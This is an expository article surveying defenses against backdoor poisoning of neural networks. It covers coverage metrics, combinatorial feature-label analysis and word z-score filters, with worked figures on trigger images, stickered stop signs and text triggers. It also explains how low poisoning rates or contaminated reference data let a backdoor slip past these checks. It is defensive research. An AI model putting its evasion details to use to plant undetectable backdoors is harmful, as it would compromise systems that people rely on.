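Engineers can also measure coverage inside a trained model by recording how its neurons respond to a set of inputs. These metrics don't require a list of weather types or altitude bands, so a trigger that nobody thought to list could still affect them. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) applies them to a poisoned model that reads handwritten digits. Some of the metrics rose when the test images contained the trigger, but an auditor would rarely have such images.

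### Neurons, sections, boundaries and pairs

A neural network passes each input through layers of neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the previous layer into a single output, its activation, written a. A structural coverage metric sets conditions on these activations and measures the share of those conditions that at least one input meets.

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced the original version, neuron coverage. Several later versions also use each neuron's lowest and highest activations on the training data, written low and high.

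| Metric | Condition | Conditions per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | a is above a threshold t | 1 |
| K-multisection coverage | a falls into a given section, out of K equal sections between low and high | K |
| Top-K coverage | The neuron is among the K most active in its layer | 1 |
| Boundary coverage | a > high, or a < low | 2 |
| Strong activation coverage | a > high | 1 |

Suppose a neuron's activations ranged from 0 to 8 in training, and three test images give 1, 3 and 9. With t = 2, neuron coverage counts the neuron as covered. With K = 4, the values 1 and 3 fill two of the four sections. The value 9 is above the recorded range, so it meets the upper boundary condition.

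*Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, adapts four more metrics from modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a rule for testing aviation and other high-integrity software. For example, if a program sounds an alarm when an aircraft is low and its landing gear is up, testers must show that each condition can by itself change whether the alarm sounds. In the neural network version, testers look for two inputs between which one neuron changes, the other neurons in its layer do not, and a neuron in the next layer changes. For each layer, "change" can mean a change in sign or in value, which gives the four metrics.

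Scores on ordinary data differ widely between metrics. For LeNet-5, a small network that recognizes digits, 10,000 clean test images gave 96% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 but only 1.2% strong activation coverage. Strong activation coverage was low because ordinary test images resemble the training images and rarely push a neuron past its recorded maximum.

### Six hundred digits with a white square

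MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Usman and colleagues added a white square to the bottom right corner of 600 training images (ε = 1%) and labeled those images 7. The trained model classified 98.63% of clean test images correctly, but only 10.38% of triggered ones. About a tenth of the digits are sevens, so a model that classifies nearly every triggered image as a 7 would have about this accuracy.

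The researchers then replaced 1% to 10% of a set of 1,000 clean test images with triggered ones. They computed 14 configurations of the metrics on each version of the set.

| As the triggered share rose to 10% | Configurations |
|---|---|
| Coverage rose | K-multisection (K = 10 and 1,000), top-K (K = 1,000), boundary, strong activation |
| Coverage barely changed | Neuron coverage (t = 0, 0.2 and 0.75), MC/DC sign–sign and value–value |
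| Coverage fell | Top-K (K = 10), neuron coverage (t = 0.5), MC/DC sign–value and value–sign |

Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 and the value–value variant were already at 100% without any triggered images, so they could not rise, and the sign–sign variant stayed at 0% throughout. Coverage in other configurations could fall because each triggered image replaced a clean one that might have been the only image to meet some condition. Adding rows to the collision-avoidance data, by contrast, could not reduce the coverage of its cells.

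The five rises show the direction of each change but not its size, because Usman and colleagues plot each metric's change as a fraction of that metric's largest change. The top-K result for K = 1,000 is also hard to interpret. By definition, raising K can never lower coverage, yet on clean LeNet-5 tests the reported figure drops from 82.4% at K = 10 to 4.9% at K = 1,000.

Counting how many inputs met each condition gave the clearest signal. On clean data, at most one input met each boundary condition. With 100 triggered images in the set, an average of 64.6 inputs met one condition over five repetitions.

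The other counts may be unreliable because the counter appears to restart at 0 after 255. In test sets of 1,000 images, no count for a single-neuron metric exceeds 255, and the highest count for neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 is 232 in two of the sets. A counter that restarts this way would give 232 for a neuron active on all 1,000 images, because 1,000 − 3 × 256 = 232. The boundary counts are too small to be affected.

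### Why the trigger pushed neurons out of range

As in the stop-sign attack, the model had to learn to recognize the square. A neuron that responds very strongly to the square can outweigh the evidence for the digit shown. Plain neuron coverage misses the strength of that response because it counts all activations above the threshold equally.

*UNIT* (2024) found the same pattern in models backdoored by eleven different attacks. It compared how strongly 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images activated the 1% of neurons in one layer that mattered most for the poisoned images. The poisoned images activated these neurons significantly more. In a model without a backdoor, images with and without a trigger produced indistinguishable activations, so the difference came from the training rather than the trigger's appearance.

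The published averages show that the effect reached few neurons in the digit model. On average, only 0.07 inputs pushed a given neuron above its maximum, so at least 92% of neurons never exceeded theirs. The average roughly halved, to 0.03, when taken over both the upper and lower boundaries, as expected if nearly all the crossings were at the top of the range.

Adversarial images can also cause crossings, even in a model with no backdoor. In a parallel experiment, Usman and colleagues replaced 100 clean images with ones they had altered to fool such a model. The highest boundary count rose from 0.8 to 69.2, slightly more than with the white square. The average was about ten times as high as with the square, at 0.68, so the adversarial images disturbed the network much more broadly. An engineer who saw only the highest count could not tell adversarial images from a backdoor trigger.

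### Clean ranges and missing triggers

Boundary counts, like STRIP, cannot expose a backdoor using only clean test images, which are usually all an auditor has. If the auditor had correctly labelled images with the trigger, comparing the model's answers with the labels would be enough. Accuracy on the same test sets fell from 98.52% with no triggered images to 89.60% when 10% of the images had the trigger. Boundary counts are more useful when labels are missing or false, as in a poisoned training set.

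They also depend on the data engineers used to record the ranges. Usman and colleagues say they used the training sets for their standard tests, but do not specify whether they used the clean or the poisoned version for the backdoor experiment. The results suggest they used the clean one. If 600 triggered images had helped set a neuron's maximum, a new triggered image would have had about a 1 in 601 chance of exceeding it, because any of 601 similar images is equally likely to be the highest. The 100 triggered test images would then have produced 0.17 crossings on average, far fewer than the 65 observed. According to the *Getting Started Guide*, the researchers' software automatically downloads the standard MNIST data, which is also consistent with their having used clean data.

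An auditor who recorded the ranges on the poisoned training set and then ran the same images through the model would find nothing, because no image can exceed a maximum that was calculated with that image included.

With a trusted reference dataset, the method could work on the training data. Suppose an auditor records the ranges on 10,000 trusted digits and then runs the 60,000 suspect images through the model. If the most affected neuron responds as it did in the experiment, about 390 of the 600 triggered images would exceed its maximum, compared with about six of the clean ones. The auditor would have to look at these counts and not at coverage. By a formula from Woo, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *K-SNAC*, T test images should cover a share of about

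T ÷ (N + T)

of the neurons when N similar images set the ranges. Here that is 60,000 ÷ 70,000, or 86%, even with no poison, so a few neurons affected by the trigger would hardly change it. The formula is only a rough guide, because it predicts 14% for the clean LeNet-5 test, far above the 1.2% that Usman and colleagues measured.

A smaller reference set also makes the trigger harder to detect. With only 1,000 trusted images, about 59 clean images would exceed a typical neuron's maximum on that set, and roughly one neuron in 700 would reach 390 crossings by chance. A rarer trigger is even harder to detect, because five triggered images would produce about three crossings, fewer than the six expected from clean images with the larger reference set.

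### A limit that one image cannot move

Woo and colleagues object to the recorded maximum for another reason, which is that a single unusual training image can set it. They found that strong activation coverage had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of test images, so the score mostly measured the size of the test set. Their replacement, K-SNAC, sets the limit at

μ + kσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activations in training. If activations follow a normal distribution, k = 2.326 puts 1% of them above the limit. The correlation with test-set size dropped to 0.20 or less.

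The researchers did not test backdoors, but triggered images would be harder to conceal with this limit. Suppose 600 triggered images among 60,000 activate a neuron at ten standard deviations above its clean mean. They would raise the k = 2.326 limit to only about 3.4 clean standard deviations above that mean, so all 600 would still exceed it, along with some 20 clean images. An auditor could therefore find them without a trusted reference.

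With five triggered images, the limit would barely change, but nearly 600 clean images would exceed it too. If the activations were exactly normal, raising k to 6 would leave only the five triggered images above the limit. Woo and colleagues warn that real activations are only approximately normal, and a harmless but unusual image could also exceed the higher limit.

A tester who doesn't have the trigger can also generate inputs that set off the backdoor. *CatchBackdoor* (2021) repeatedly alters an ordinary image and follows the most influential path of neurons through the network. In its example, an MNIST model with a 10% poisoning rate, 30 rounds produced an image that used the same path as real triggered images and received the attacker's label. The method needs no triggered examples, but the poisoning rate in this example is ten times the one Usman and colleagues used.

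### Surprise adequacy

Boundary metrics examine one neuron at a time. Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed a broader measure, called surprise, in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018). An input's surprise is how far its activations lie from those seen in training, and they argue that a good test input should be "sufficiently but not overtly surprising". The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes two versions of the measure. One estimates how likely the model is to have seen a similar input in training, and the other measures the distance between lists of activations. To turn surprise into a coverage metric, engineers divide its range into intervals and count how many contain at least one test input.

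In a later evaluation, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023), in *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing*, found that surprise reliably predicted whether a model's answer was correct and could detect adversarial examples. For backdoors, the closest test is older. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, used a density measure that works on the same principle as the likelihood version. For an input x that the model labels t, it is

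density(x) = average of exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² ÷ h²),

where φ gives the activations in the last hidden layer, h sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, and the average runs over reference images xᵢ with label t. A low density is suspicious. A triggered 3 that the model calls a 1 is compared with real ones, which it doesn't resemble, so this measure combines features with labels in a way that plain coverage does not.

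They also tried local intrinsic dimensionality, which compares an input's distances to its nearest neighbours, and a check for label switching. To check for label switching, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations and looked for inputs whose predicted label changed abruptly between layers. The table gives the chance that each method ranks a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5.

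| Trigger | Density | Local dimensionality | Label switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square on digits | 0.9999 | 0.967 | 0.999 |
| White square on traffic signs | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.963 |
| Square on faces | 0.996 | 0.877 | 0.949 |
| Watermark across faces | 0.709 | 0.759 | 0.957 |

Density worked almost perfectly for small squares but poorly for a watermark spread over the whole face. Label switching scored well on all four triggers, which suggests that the path an input takes through the layers can reveal a backdoor even when its final position looks fairly normal. The detector *TED++* (2025) also works layer by layer. In its example, poisoned images are indistinguishable from clean ones in an early layer but begin to drift away from the clean images of their class in a later one.

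Jin and colleagues assumed that the defender had enough clean reference images, and in the digit experiment they poisoned 10% of the training set. Their results would be worse if the reference images included poisoned ones. In Usman and colleagues' training set, triggered images make up almost a tenth of the images labelled 7. A new triggered image would have close neighbours among them, so its nearest-neighbour distance would look ordinary and its density would be higher than it should be.

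### The debate over neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* introduced neuron coverage because almost any input to a neural network runs the same lines of code, so ordinary code coverage reveals little about the network. In contrast, the full MNIST test set covered only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three digit-reading networks. The paper concluded that neuron coverage was a significantly better measure of test thoroughness than code coverage.

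The main criticism of neuron coverage (NC) is that raising it does not make a test set better at finding faults. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) modified two standard attack algorithms to also increase neuron coverage, and generated 2,095 test sets for eight models. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the share of attacks that succeeded in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Images also tended to be less natural when coverage was higher. The researchers say they "do not claim that NC is useless", but warn against generating tests just to raise it.

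Defenders of the approach have two replies. Woo and colleagues argue that engineers should treat coverage as a diagnostic for finding activations that a test set leaves unexplored, not as a target. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, found that retraining on the results of gradient-based attacks, which calculate the most damaging change to an input, did not repair the faults that coverage-driven methods had found. Coverage-driven methods can therefore find different faults from those attacks, even if they find fewer. Neither reply shows that measuring coverage on clean inputs would reveal a backdoor.

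Neural Coverage (NLC), introduced in 2023, drops thresholds and measures how widely activations spread and how neurons vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) criticizes NLC because its score can fall when engineers add tests. Two inputs with activations of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100, but adding +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's inventors avoid this by updating the score only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in experiments. For a rare trigger, the larger problem is that variance is an average over the whole dataset, so five images in 60,000 with activations ten standard deviations from the mean would raise a neuron's variance by only 0.8%.

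Even when engineers know a model has a backdoor, finding the neurons responsible is difficult. *BDefects4NN* (2024) tested six methods for this, two from software engineering and four designed for backdoors, and their average localization score was 17.64%.

The newest study, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested several coverage metrics on five language models, using adversarial examples instead of backdoors. The metrics tracked the variety of a test set fairly well, rising with the spread of inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and with the number of categories in 30. But inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. Most of the increase in coverage came from the inputs being new to the test set, so an auditor who saw coverage rise would still have to check whether the model's answers were wrong.

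## Combinatorial coverage turned around to look for unexpected combinations

Combinatorial coverage measures how many small combinations of conditions, such as pairs or triples, a dataset contains. Engineers normally use it to find combinations missing from training data. With two changes, it could instead list combinations that are present but unexpected, which might include a trigger paired with the wrong label.

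### Pairs and triples instead of whole cells

The method comes from software testing. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, cite studies in which one or two input parameters caused most software failures, and progressively fewer failures involved three or more. Testers can therefore find most faults by covering every combination of a few parameter values, without testing every possible full set of inputs.

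Let t be the number of factors in a combination. If n factors have v values each, the number of possible t-way combinations is

C(n, t) × v^t,

where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors out of n. Coverage is again the share of combinations with at least one example. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with four tests of a system that has four yes-or-no factors. There are six pairs of factors with four combinations of values each, or 24 in total. The tests contain 19 of them, so coverage is 79%.

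Twenty factors with four values each give 1,140 groups of three factors. Each group has 64 possible combinations of values, for a total of 72,960 triples. If each combination of all the factors had its own cell, as in the collision-avoidance dataset, there would be more than a trillion cells. Every image contains 1,140 triples, so a dataset of ordinary size can cover many of the 72,960. Large collections still have gaps. Kuhn and colleagues describe a NASA spacecraft project with nearly 7,500 tests in which even some pairs were missing.

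### Set-difference coverage and the aeroplane images

In *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted the measure to compare two datasets. Set-difference combinatorial coverage (SDCC) is the share of one dataset's combinations that do not appear in the other. If T_t and S_t are the sets of t-way combinations in datasets T and S, then

SDCC_t(T \ S) = |T_t \ S_t| ÷ |T_t|.

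The value is 0 if S contains every combination in T, and 1 if it contains none of them. Swapping T and S usually gives a different result.

Lanus and colleagues wanted to predict whether a model trained on one dataset would work on another. Their example used small satellite images, some showing an aeroplane, with 21,151 from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. The images came with little descriptive data, so the researchers calculated twelve features from the pixels, such as average redness and variation in brightness, and divided each into three bins.

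In *ATTL*, Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues report that a model trained on the southern images was 98% accurate on southern images but only 92.19% accurate on northern ones. A model trained on the northern images lost no accuracy in the south, although it had about half as much training data. SDCC fits this pattern. Of the 67 pairs of a feature value and a label in the northern data, eight (12%) were missing from the southern data, while only one of the 60 southern pairs (2%) was missing from the northern data. This is a single comparison of two datasets, so it doesn't establish how well SDCC predicts accuracy.

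Ahamed and colleagues also used the missing combinations to choose extra training images. Adding 395 northern images with combinations that the southern data lacked raised accuracy to 96.47%, compared with 96.15% after adding 879 randomly chosen northern images.

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. At 15 degrees, 161 of the 10,000 images contained at least one pair of factor values missing from the upright data. The classifier was 81% accurate on those images and 96% accurate on the rest. At 45 degrees, its accuracy was 18% and 49%, respectively.

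An engineer would have learned less from the overall ratio than from the list of images with new combinations. The ratio, which is the share of pairs in the rotated data that were missing from the upright data, stayed between 5% and 10% at every angle, while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. The opposite ratio, the share of upright pairs missing from the rotated data, rose steadily as accuracy fell.

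### Reversing the comparison and adding the label

To find gaps in training data, engineers take the combinations that occur in operation and remove those that also occur in training. To look for poison, they would take the combinations in the suspect training data D and remove those in a trusted reference dataset R:

new combinations = D_t \ R_t.

Software testers use a similar subtraction to locate faults. They list the combinations in failed tests and remove any that also occur in passed tests. If the program is deterministic, a combination from a passed test cannot be enough to cause the failure. The subtraction is less precise for training data because engineers don't know which images are poisoned, so they have to use the whole suspect dataset in place of the failed tests.

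The ε bound on distances between distributions does not apply to this list, because the list records only whether a combination is present. One poisoned image can add a new combination whether the dataset has a thousand images or a billion.

The second change is to treat the label as a factor. Cody and colleagues already do this with the digit shown, and Ahamed and colleagues have a "label-centric" method that counts only combinations that include the label. They use labels to describe the contexts in which a model has seen each class. In a search for poison, including the label makes it possible to flag a new pairing of a familiar feature with a familiar label.

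Apparently no one has published a test of either change on poisoned data. The closest experiment, by Usman and colleagues, measured neuron coverage in a poisoned network rather than coverage of combinations of recorded factors. The numbers in the next two sections are therefore calculations for hypothetical datasets, unless they come from a named study.

### Five stickered stop signs among 10,000 images

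Suppose a company has 10,000 road-sign photographs, each labelled "stop" or "speed limit". An attacker has poisoned five of them (ε = 0.05%), which show stop signs with a yellow square but are labelled "speed limit".

The company also has 2,000 trusted images, which contain every combination of weather, road type, time of day, speed and label. Eight of them show correctly labelled stop signs with ordinary stickers, and those eight include both values of each of the four conditions. No speed-limit sign has a sticker in either the trusted images or the clean images in the suspect dataset.

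| Recorded factors | Possible pairs | New pairs in the suspect data |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, road, time, speed | 24 | None |
| Weather, road, time, speed, label | 40 | None |
| Weather, road, time, speed, sticker | 40 | None |
| Weather, road, time, speed, sticker, label | 60 | Sticker with "speed limit" |

Without the sticker factor, larger combinations don't help, because the trusted data already has every combination of the four conditions and the label, and a poisoned image can't add a new one. Without the label, the poisoned images look like other stickered signs. Only the full set of factors gives a new pair, and that pair identifies the five poisoned images. The sticker tag doesn't need to distinguish a yellow square from other stickers.

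The SDCC of the suspect data would be 1 ÷ 60, or about 2%. Ahamed and colleagues measured the same value for the transfer that caused no loss of accuracy, so the ratio alone might reassure an engineer.

If the search included triples, the sticker and the label "speed limit" would appear again with each condition found in the poisoned images, adding up to eight entries for one cause. Kuhn and colleagues filter out larger combinations that contain a smaller one already on the list, which would leave only the original pair. Some triggers can still only be found by checking larger combinations, such as the table trigger that Pleiter and colleagues built from three common values, which would be a new triple even if every pair within it was common.

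The result also depends heavily on the trusted data. If that data contained no stickers, the sticker itself would be new, and engineers could find it without using labels. But a single trusted speed-limit sign with an ordinary sticker would remove the suspicious pair from the list.

Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) later proposed combination frequency differencing, which compares how often combinations occur. If one of the 2,000 trusted images showed a stickered speed-limit sign, engineers would expect about five in the suspect data. The five poisoned images would bring the total to about ten, and the engineers would need a significance test to judge whether the excess could be due to chance.

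Contaminated trusted data has a similar effect. If the company drew its 2,000 reference images at random from a large pool with the same 0.05% poisoning rate, it would have a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned image. That image would be enough to hide the other five.

Recording the outline of each sign could expose the attack without any record of stickers. An octagonal outline with the label "speed limit" would be a new pair if the trusted labels were all correct. Ordinary labelling mistakes would create the same pair, though. If 1% of 5,000 stop signs in the suspect data were mislabelled by accident, reviewers would see about 50 of those along with the five poisoned images. They might still notice that five had the same yellow square. Checking outlines against labels would miss a clean-label attack that put the square on real speed-limit signs, but checking stickers against labels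 would expose it.

### How many innocent combinations would be flagged

Some harmless combinations are so rare that they occur in the suspect data but not in the smaller trusted dataset. If a combination has probability p in each clean image, the chance that it occurs at least once in N suspect images and never in M trusted ones is about

(1 − e^(−Np)) × e^(−Mp).

With 10,000 suspect images and 2,000 trusted ones, a combination that occurs in 1 of every 100 images has almost no chance of being on the list of unexpected combinations. The chance rises to 14% for a combination that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 images, and to 52% for 1 of every 10,000.

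The total depends on how many rare combinations there are. Suppose the dataset has two equally common labels and engineers record 20 independent factors. Each factor has four values, which occur in 70%, 20%, 9% and 1% of images. Summing the formula over all combinations gives these expected numbers of innocent entries.

| Type of combination | Possible combinations | Innocent entries | Entries with at least five suspect images |
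|---|---|---|---|
| Label and one factor | 160 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Two factors | 3,040 | 168 | 67 |
| Label and two factors | 6,080 | 545 | 245 |
| Three factors | 72,960 | About 12,250 | About 3,000 |

The list for pairs of a label and one factor value is the best place to start because it is short and a simple trigger would appear there. But it grows quickly with the number of labels. With 50 equally common labels instead of two, about 600 of the 4,000 possible pairs would be on the list for innocent reasons.

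Using 10,000 trusted images instead of 2,000 would reduce the number of innocent entries for a label and two factors from 545 to about 100. Requiring at least five suspect images per entry also shortens the list, as the last column shows, but it would miss an attack that used fewer than five.

Real factors are not independent, so experiments on real images are a useful check. Ahamed and colleagues counted the northern aeroplane images that contained a combination missing from the southern data. The southern dataset stands in for the trusted reference here, and neither dataset was deliberately poisoned.

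| Combination | Images flagged, out of 10,849 | Share | Review time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and two features | 150 | 1.4% | 2.5 hours |
| Label and three features | 395 | 3.6% | 6.6 hours |
| Label and four features | 879 | 8.1% | 14.7 hours |

If five poisoned images with new combinations were added to the first group, they would make up about 3% of the 155 images to review, but less than 0.05% of the whole dataset. A reviewer would have a reasonable chance of noticing a visible sticker in those five images, but not a faint blended pattern.

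These counts partly reflect differences between the two regions. A poorly matched reference can produce many more new pairs. With upright digits as the reference, 1.6% of images rotated by 15 degrees had a new pair, compared with 31.5% of those rotated by 90 degrees. A company that used trusted summer photographs to check a winter dataset would face the same problem.

Kuhn and colleagues treat the list of suspicious combinations as a starting point. Software testers often run new tests to find out which combination causes a failure. Similarly, once a reviewer had noticed the yellow squares, engineers could add one to trusted photographs of stop signs and give the altered photographs to the trained model. If the model then called them speed-limit signs, the engineers would have direct evidence of a backdoor.

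### Choosing factors when the trigger is unknown

This kind of search depends on which factors the engineers record. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of tests for models that answer questions about images, says that in combinatorial testing "the factorization determines the guarantee". Lanus and Freeman (2025) warn in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that coverage can be misleading if it includes unimportant factors or leaves out important ones.

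Lanus and Freeman describe a way to choose factors by experiment. Researchers remove one combination at a time from the training data, train a new model, and compare its performance on test images with and without that combination. In a dataset of satellite images with labelled aircraft, image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both accuracy measures, but a measure of camera angle affected neither.

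This procedure could lead engineers to drop the factor they need to find the backdoor. Stickers might make little difference to accuracy on trusted data, so "sticker" would look unimportant. Removing the combination of sticker and "speed limit" from the poisoned data would change how the model read stickered stop signs, but engineers would run that experiment only if they had already recorded which images had stickers.

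Simple pixel measurements don't require naming the trigger, but they can easily miss it. The aeroplane images are 20 by 20 pixels, so a 2 by 2 white square covers 1% of the image. It can change the average brightness by at most 1% of the full scale, which would rarely move an image from one of three wide bins to another.

Engineers could instead take factors from a learned representation, such as an image embedding. Cody and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, on upright digits. They reduced the compressed descriptions to two dimensions and divided the result into 25 regions. They then used an image's region as a factor, along with its digit, whether it had a closed loop and how much ink it contained. In early experiments without the region factor, they found no correlation between coverage and error.

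A region factor might reveal some mislabelled images. If a poisoned 3 were labelled 7 and fell into a region with no trusted 7s, its region and label would form a new pair. But that would depend on the shape of the digit, not on the trigger. A small square might not move the image to another region, so a clean-label attack could go unnoticed.

Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, tried a method that also uses labels. Metric learning finds a representation that places examples with the same label close together and those with different labels farther apart. Cody and Freeman applied three versions of it to six public datasets, on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer, and divided each dimension of the new representation into five bins. They then measured how well SDCC separated the test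 examples a classifier got right from those it got wrong.

Cody and Freeman made 18 comparisons, one for each dataset at each combination size (pairs, triples and combinations of four). The best learned representation did better than the original features in ten, about as well in five, and worse in three, all from the rice dataset. The comparison somewhat favours metric learning, because they chose the best of the three versions in each case after seeing the results.

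The study did not involve poisoned data. Cody and Freeman used labels to train the representations on all the available data. If engineers did the same with poisoned data, training would pull stop signs labelled "speed limit" towards real speed-limit signs. The poisoned images could end up in the same bins as clean images with that label, in which case no new combination would appear.

Engineers could train the representation only on trusted data, so that false labels could not influence it. But then the representation might not record the trigger, because the yellow square would not help tell signs apart in that data. A general-purpose image network trained elsewhere might register the square, but the square might not fall into its own bin.

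A model trained on the suspect data is more likely to represent the trigger, since the backdoor depends on recognising it. Engineers could treat each neuron's activation as a factor and look for combinations of activation and label that never occur with trusted images. *M$^3$-Test* cites DeepCT, a method that studies combinations of neuron activations, though not for this purpose. This search would work only after training, and the number of combinations would again be a problem. With two labels, a layer of 512 neurons with five activation bins each would give 5,120 activation-label pairs, but almost 3.3 million pairs of activations from different neurons.

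## Testing each pattern for an unusual link to one label

A list of combinations absent from trusted data records only whether a pair occurs, so one harmless example can take the trigger off the list. A label-conditional statistic uses the counts instead and doesn't require trusted data. For each pattern in a dataset, engineers check whether too many of the examples containing it have the same label. Researchers have mostly tried this on text, where the patterns can be single words.

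### The z-score of a word

Suppose n training examples contain a certain word, and a share p̂ of them have a certain label. If the word had no link to the label, p̂ would be close to p₀, the label's share of the whole dataset. The z-score divides the difference by the sampling error:

z = (p̂ − p₀) ÷ √(p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n).

When all n examples have the label, the score simplifies to √(n(1 − p₀) ÷ p₀). With ten equally common labels, a word that appears in 50 examples, all with the same label, scores √450 ≈ 21. In dataset B of the ten-row table, the sticker scores only √2 ≈ 1.4, because it appears on two signs and there are two labels.

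As with the stickered signs, adding examples without the word doesn't lower the z-score, but adding clean examples that contain it does. If the word also appeared in 1,000 clean examples, spread evenly over the ten labels, the z-score would fall from 21 to 4.6.

### Ordinary words that predict a label

The test comes from research on accidental bias. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) starts from the strict principle that no single word should reveal the label in a task that requires understanding language. For example, positive film reviews often contain "amazing", but a sarcastic review can contain it too.

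They applied the test to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"), so p₀ is one third. Because they were testing 28,000 different words, they used a strict threshold, equivalent to a z-score of about 5, but a large number of words still exceeded it. The words "for" and "to" had the highest scores for the "neutral" label.

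Such common words can reach the threshold with only a slight imbalance. A word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36% of its examples to have the same label, while a word that occurs 100 times needs 57%. A word that occurs 12 times can't reach the threshold even if all 12 examples have the same label.

Gardner and colleagues also explain why more data makes this worse. They model human bias as a person who discards a fraction r of the examples in which a word comes with an unexpected label. With two labels, the expected label's share of the word's remaining examples is 1 ÷ (2 − r), however much data the person collects. For r = 0.1 the share is 52.6%, which gives a z-score of 0.5 with 100 examples, 5.3 with 10,000 and 53 with a million. A trigger in five poisoned examples would score 2.2 in all three datasets, so more and more ordinary words outrank it as the dataset grows.

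These biases affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave a trained model single words from SNLI and compared those with high and low z-scores. On average, the high-scoring words raised the model's probability for their label by 8 to 15 percentage points. Such words are a real weakness in the data, though not an attack.

### Filtering four poisoned datasets

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, turned the test into a filter against backdoors. They poisoned 20% of each of four datasets in three ways:

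- **Rare words.** They inserted meaningless strings such as "cf" and "mb" at random positions.
- **A fixed sentence.** They added "I watched this movie" to film reviews and "no cross, no crown" to the other texts.
- **Sentence structure.** They paraphrased each text to fit a rare grammatical template that opens with a subordinate clause.

The filter computes a z-score for each word-label pair and deletes the examples that produce extreme scores. The table shows the share of poisoned examples the filter missed, followed by the share of clean examples it deleted.

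| Dataset | Training examples | Rare words | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, two labels) | 67,349 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 24.6% | 1.2% / 26.5% |
| OLID (offensive language, two labels) | 11,916 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 3.9% | 1.2% / 1.1% |
| AG News (news topics, four labels) | 108,000 | 0% / 3.6% | 0% / 5.5% | 25.9% / 12.1% |
| QNLI (questions and answers, two labels) | 100,000 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.3% | 0.5% / 2.9% |

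The filter probably deleted so many clean film reviews under the fixed-sentence attack because "I watched this movie" consists of common words. The attack tied those words to the "negative" label, which would lead the filter to delete ordinary reviews that contained them.

He and colleagues also applied the same test to grammatical structure, using paths through each sentence's parse tree, and combined the two filters. After the combined filter, the rare words caused a model trained on the film reviews to misclassify 9.0% of the time, down from 100% and equal to the rate for a model trained on clean data. Across the twelve cases, between 56% and 81% of the examples remained after filtering.

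Removing most of the poisoned examples did not always stop the attack. On AG News, the combined filter removed 92.8% of those with the rare sentence structure, but the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time. In a dataset the size of AG News, the remaining 7.2% would be several hundred examples or more, and whether an attack succeeds depends heavily on how many poisoned examples remain.

The choice of pattern mattered just as much. When He and colleagues tested pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words, the rare-word attack again succeeded 100% of the time. The attack placed its trigger strings at random positions, so each string had many different neighbours and no single pair occurred often enough to stand out.

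A poisoning rate of 20% is far higher than an attacker needs. He and colleagues therefore repeated the sentence-structure attack at lower rates with the single-word filter. At 1%, it missed 0.4% of the poisoned examples in QNLI and 17.1% in the film reviews, and wrongly deleted about a fifth of the clean examples in both. Two rival methods that look for outliers in a trained model's internal representations missed 99.3% and 71.8% of the poison in QNLI at that rate. (The published figures for 5% and 10% are identical for the two datasets, which may be a copying error.)

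Even 1% of the film reviews is 673 examples. The filter's cut-off was 18 standard deviations from the average score, so it could not detect a trigger that appeared in only a handful of examples. If z-scores varied only by chance, their standard deviation would be about 1, and a trigger that always came with one of two equally common labels would need 18² = 324 examples to reach the cut-off. With ten equally common labels, it would need 36. Gardner and colleagues found that the scores of ordinary words vary much more than chance predicts, so the real requirement is higher.

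### Later versions of the test

Later work mostly adds a second step, checking how a suspicious word affects a trained model. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) first uses a log-likelihood ratio to compare how often each word occurs under different labels. In a sentiment dataset with 5% poison, the trigger "seriously" had the highest score, 2.71, but the next word was close at 2.34. The researchers then inserted each candidate into negative examples and measured how often the model changed its answer to "positive". Together, the two results identified "seriously" as the trigger.

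*Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (2024) uses a similar insertion test. The defense first looks for elements that recur in the training data, including words such as "I" and "is". It then discards these words because adding them to a sentence doesn't flip the prediction.

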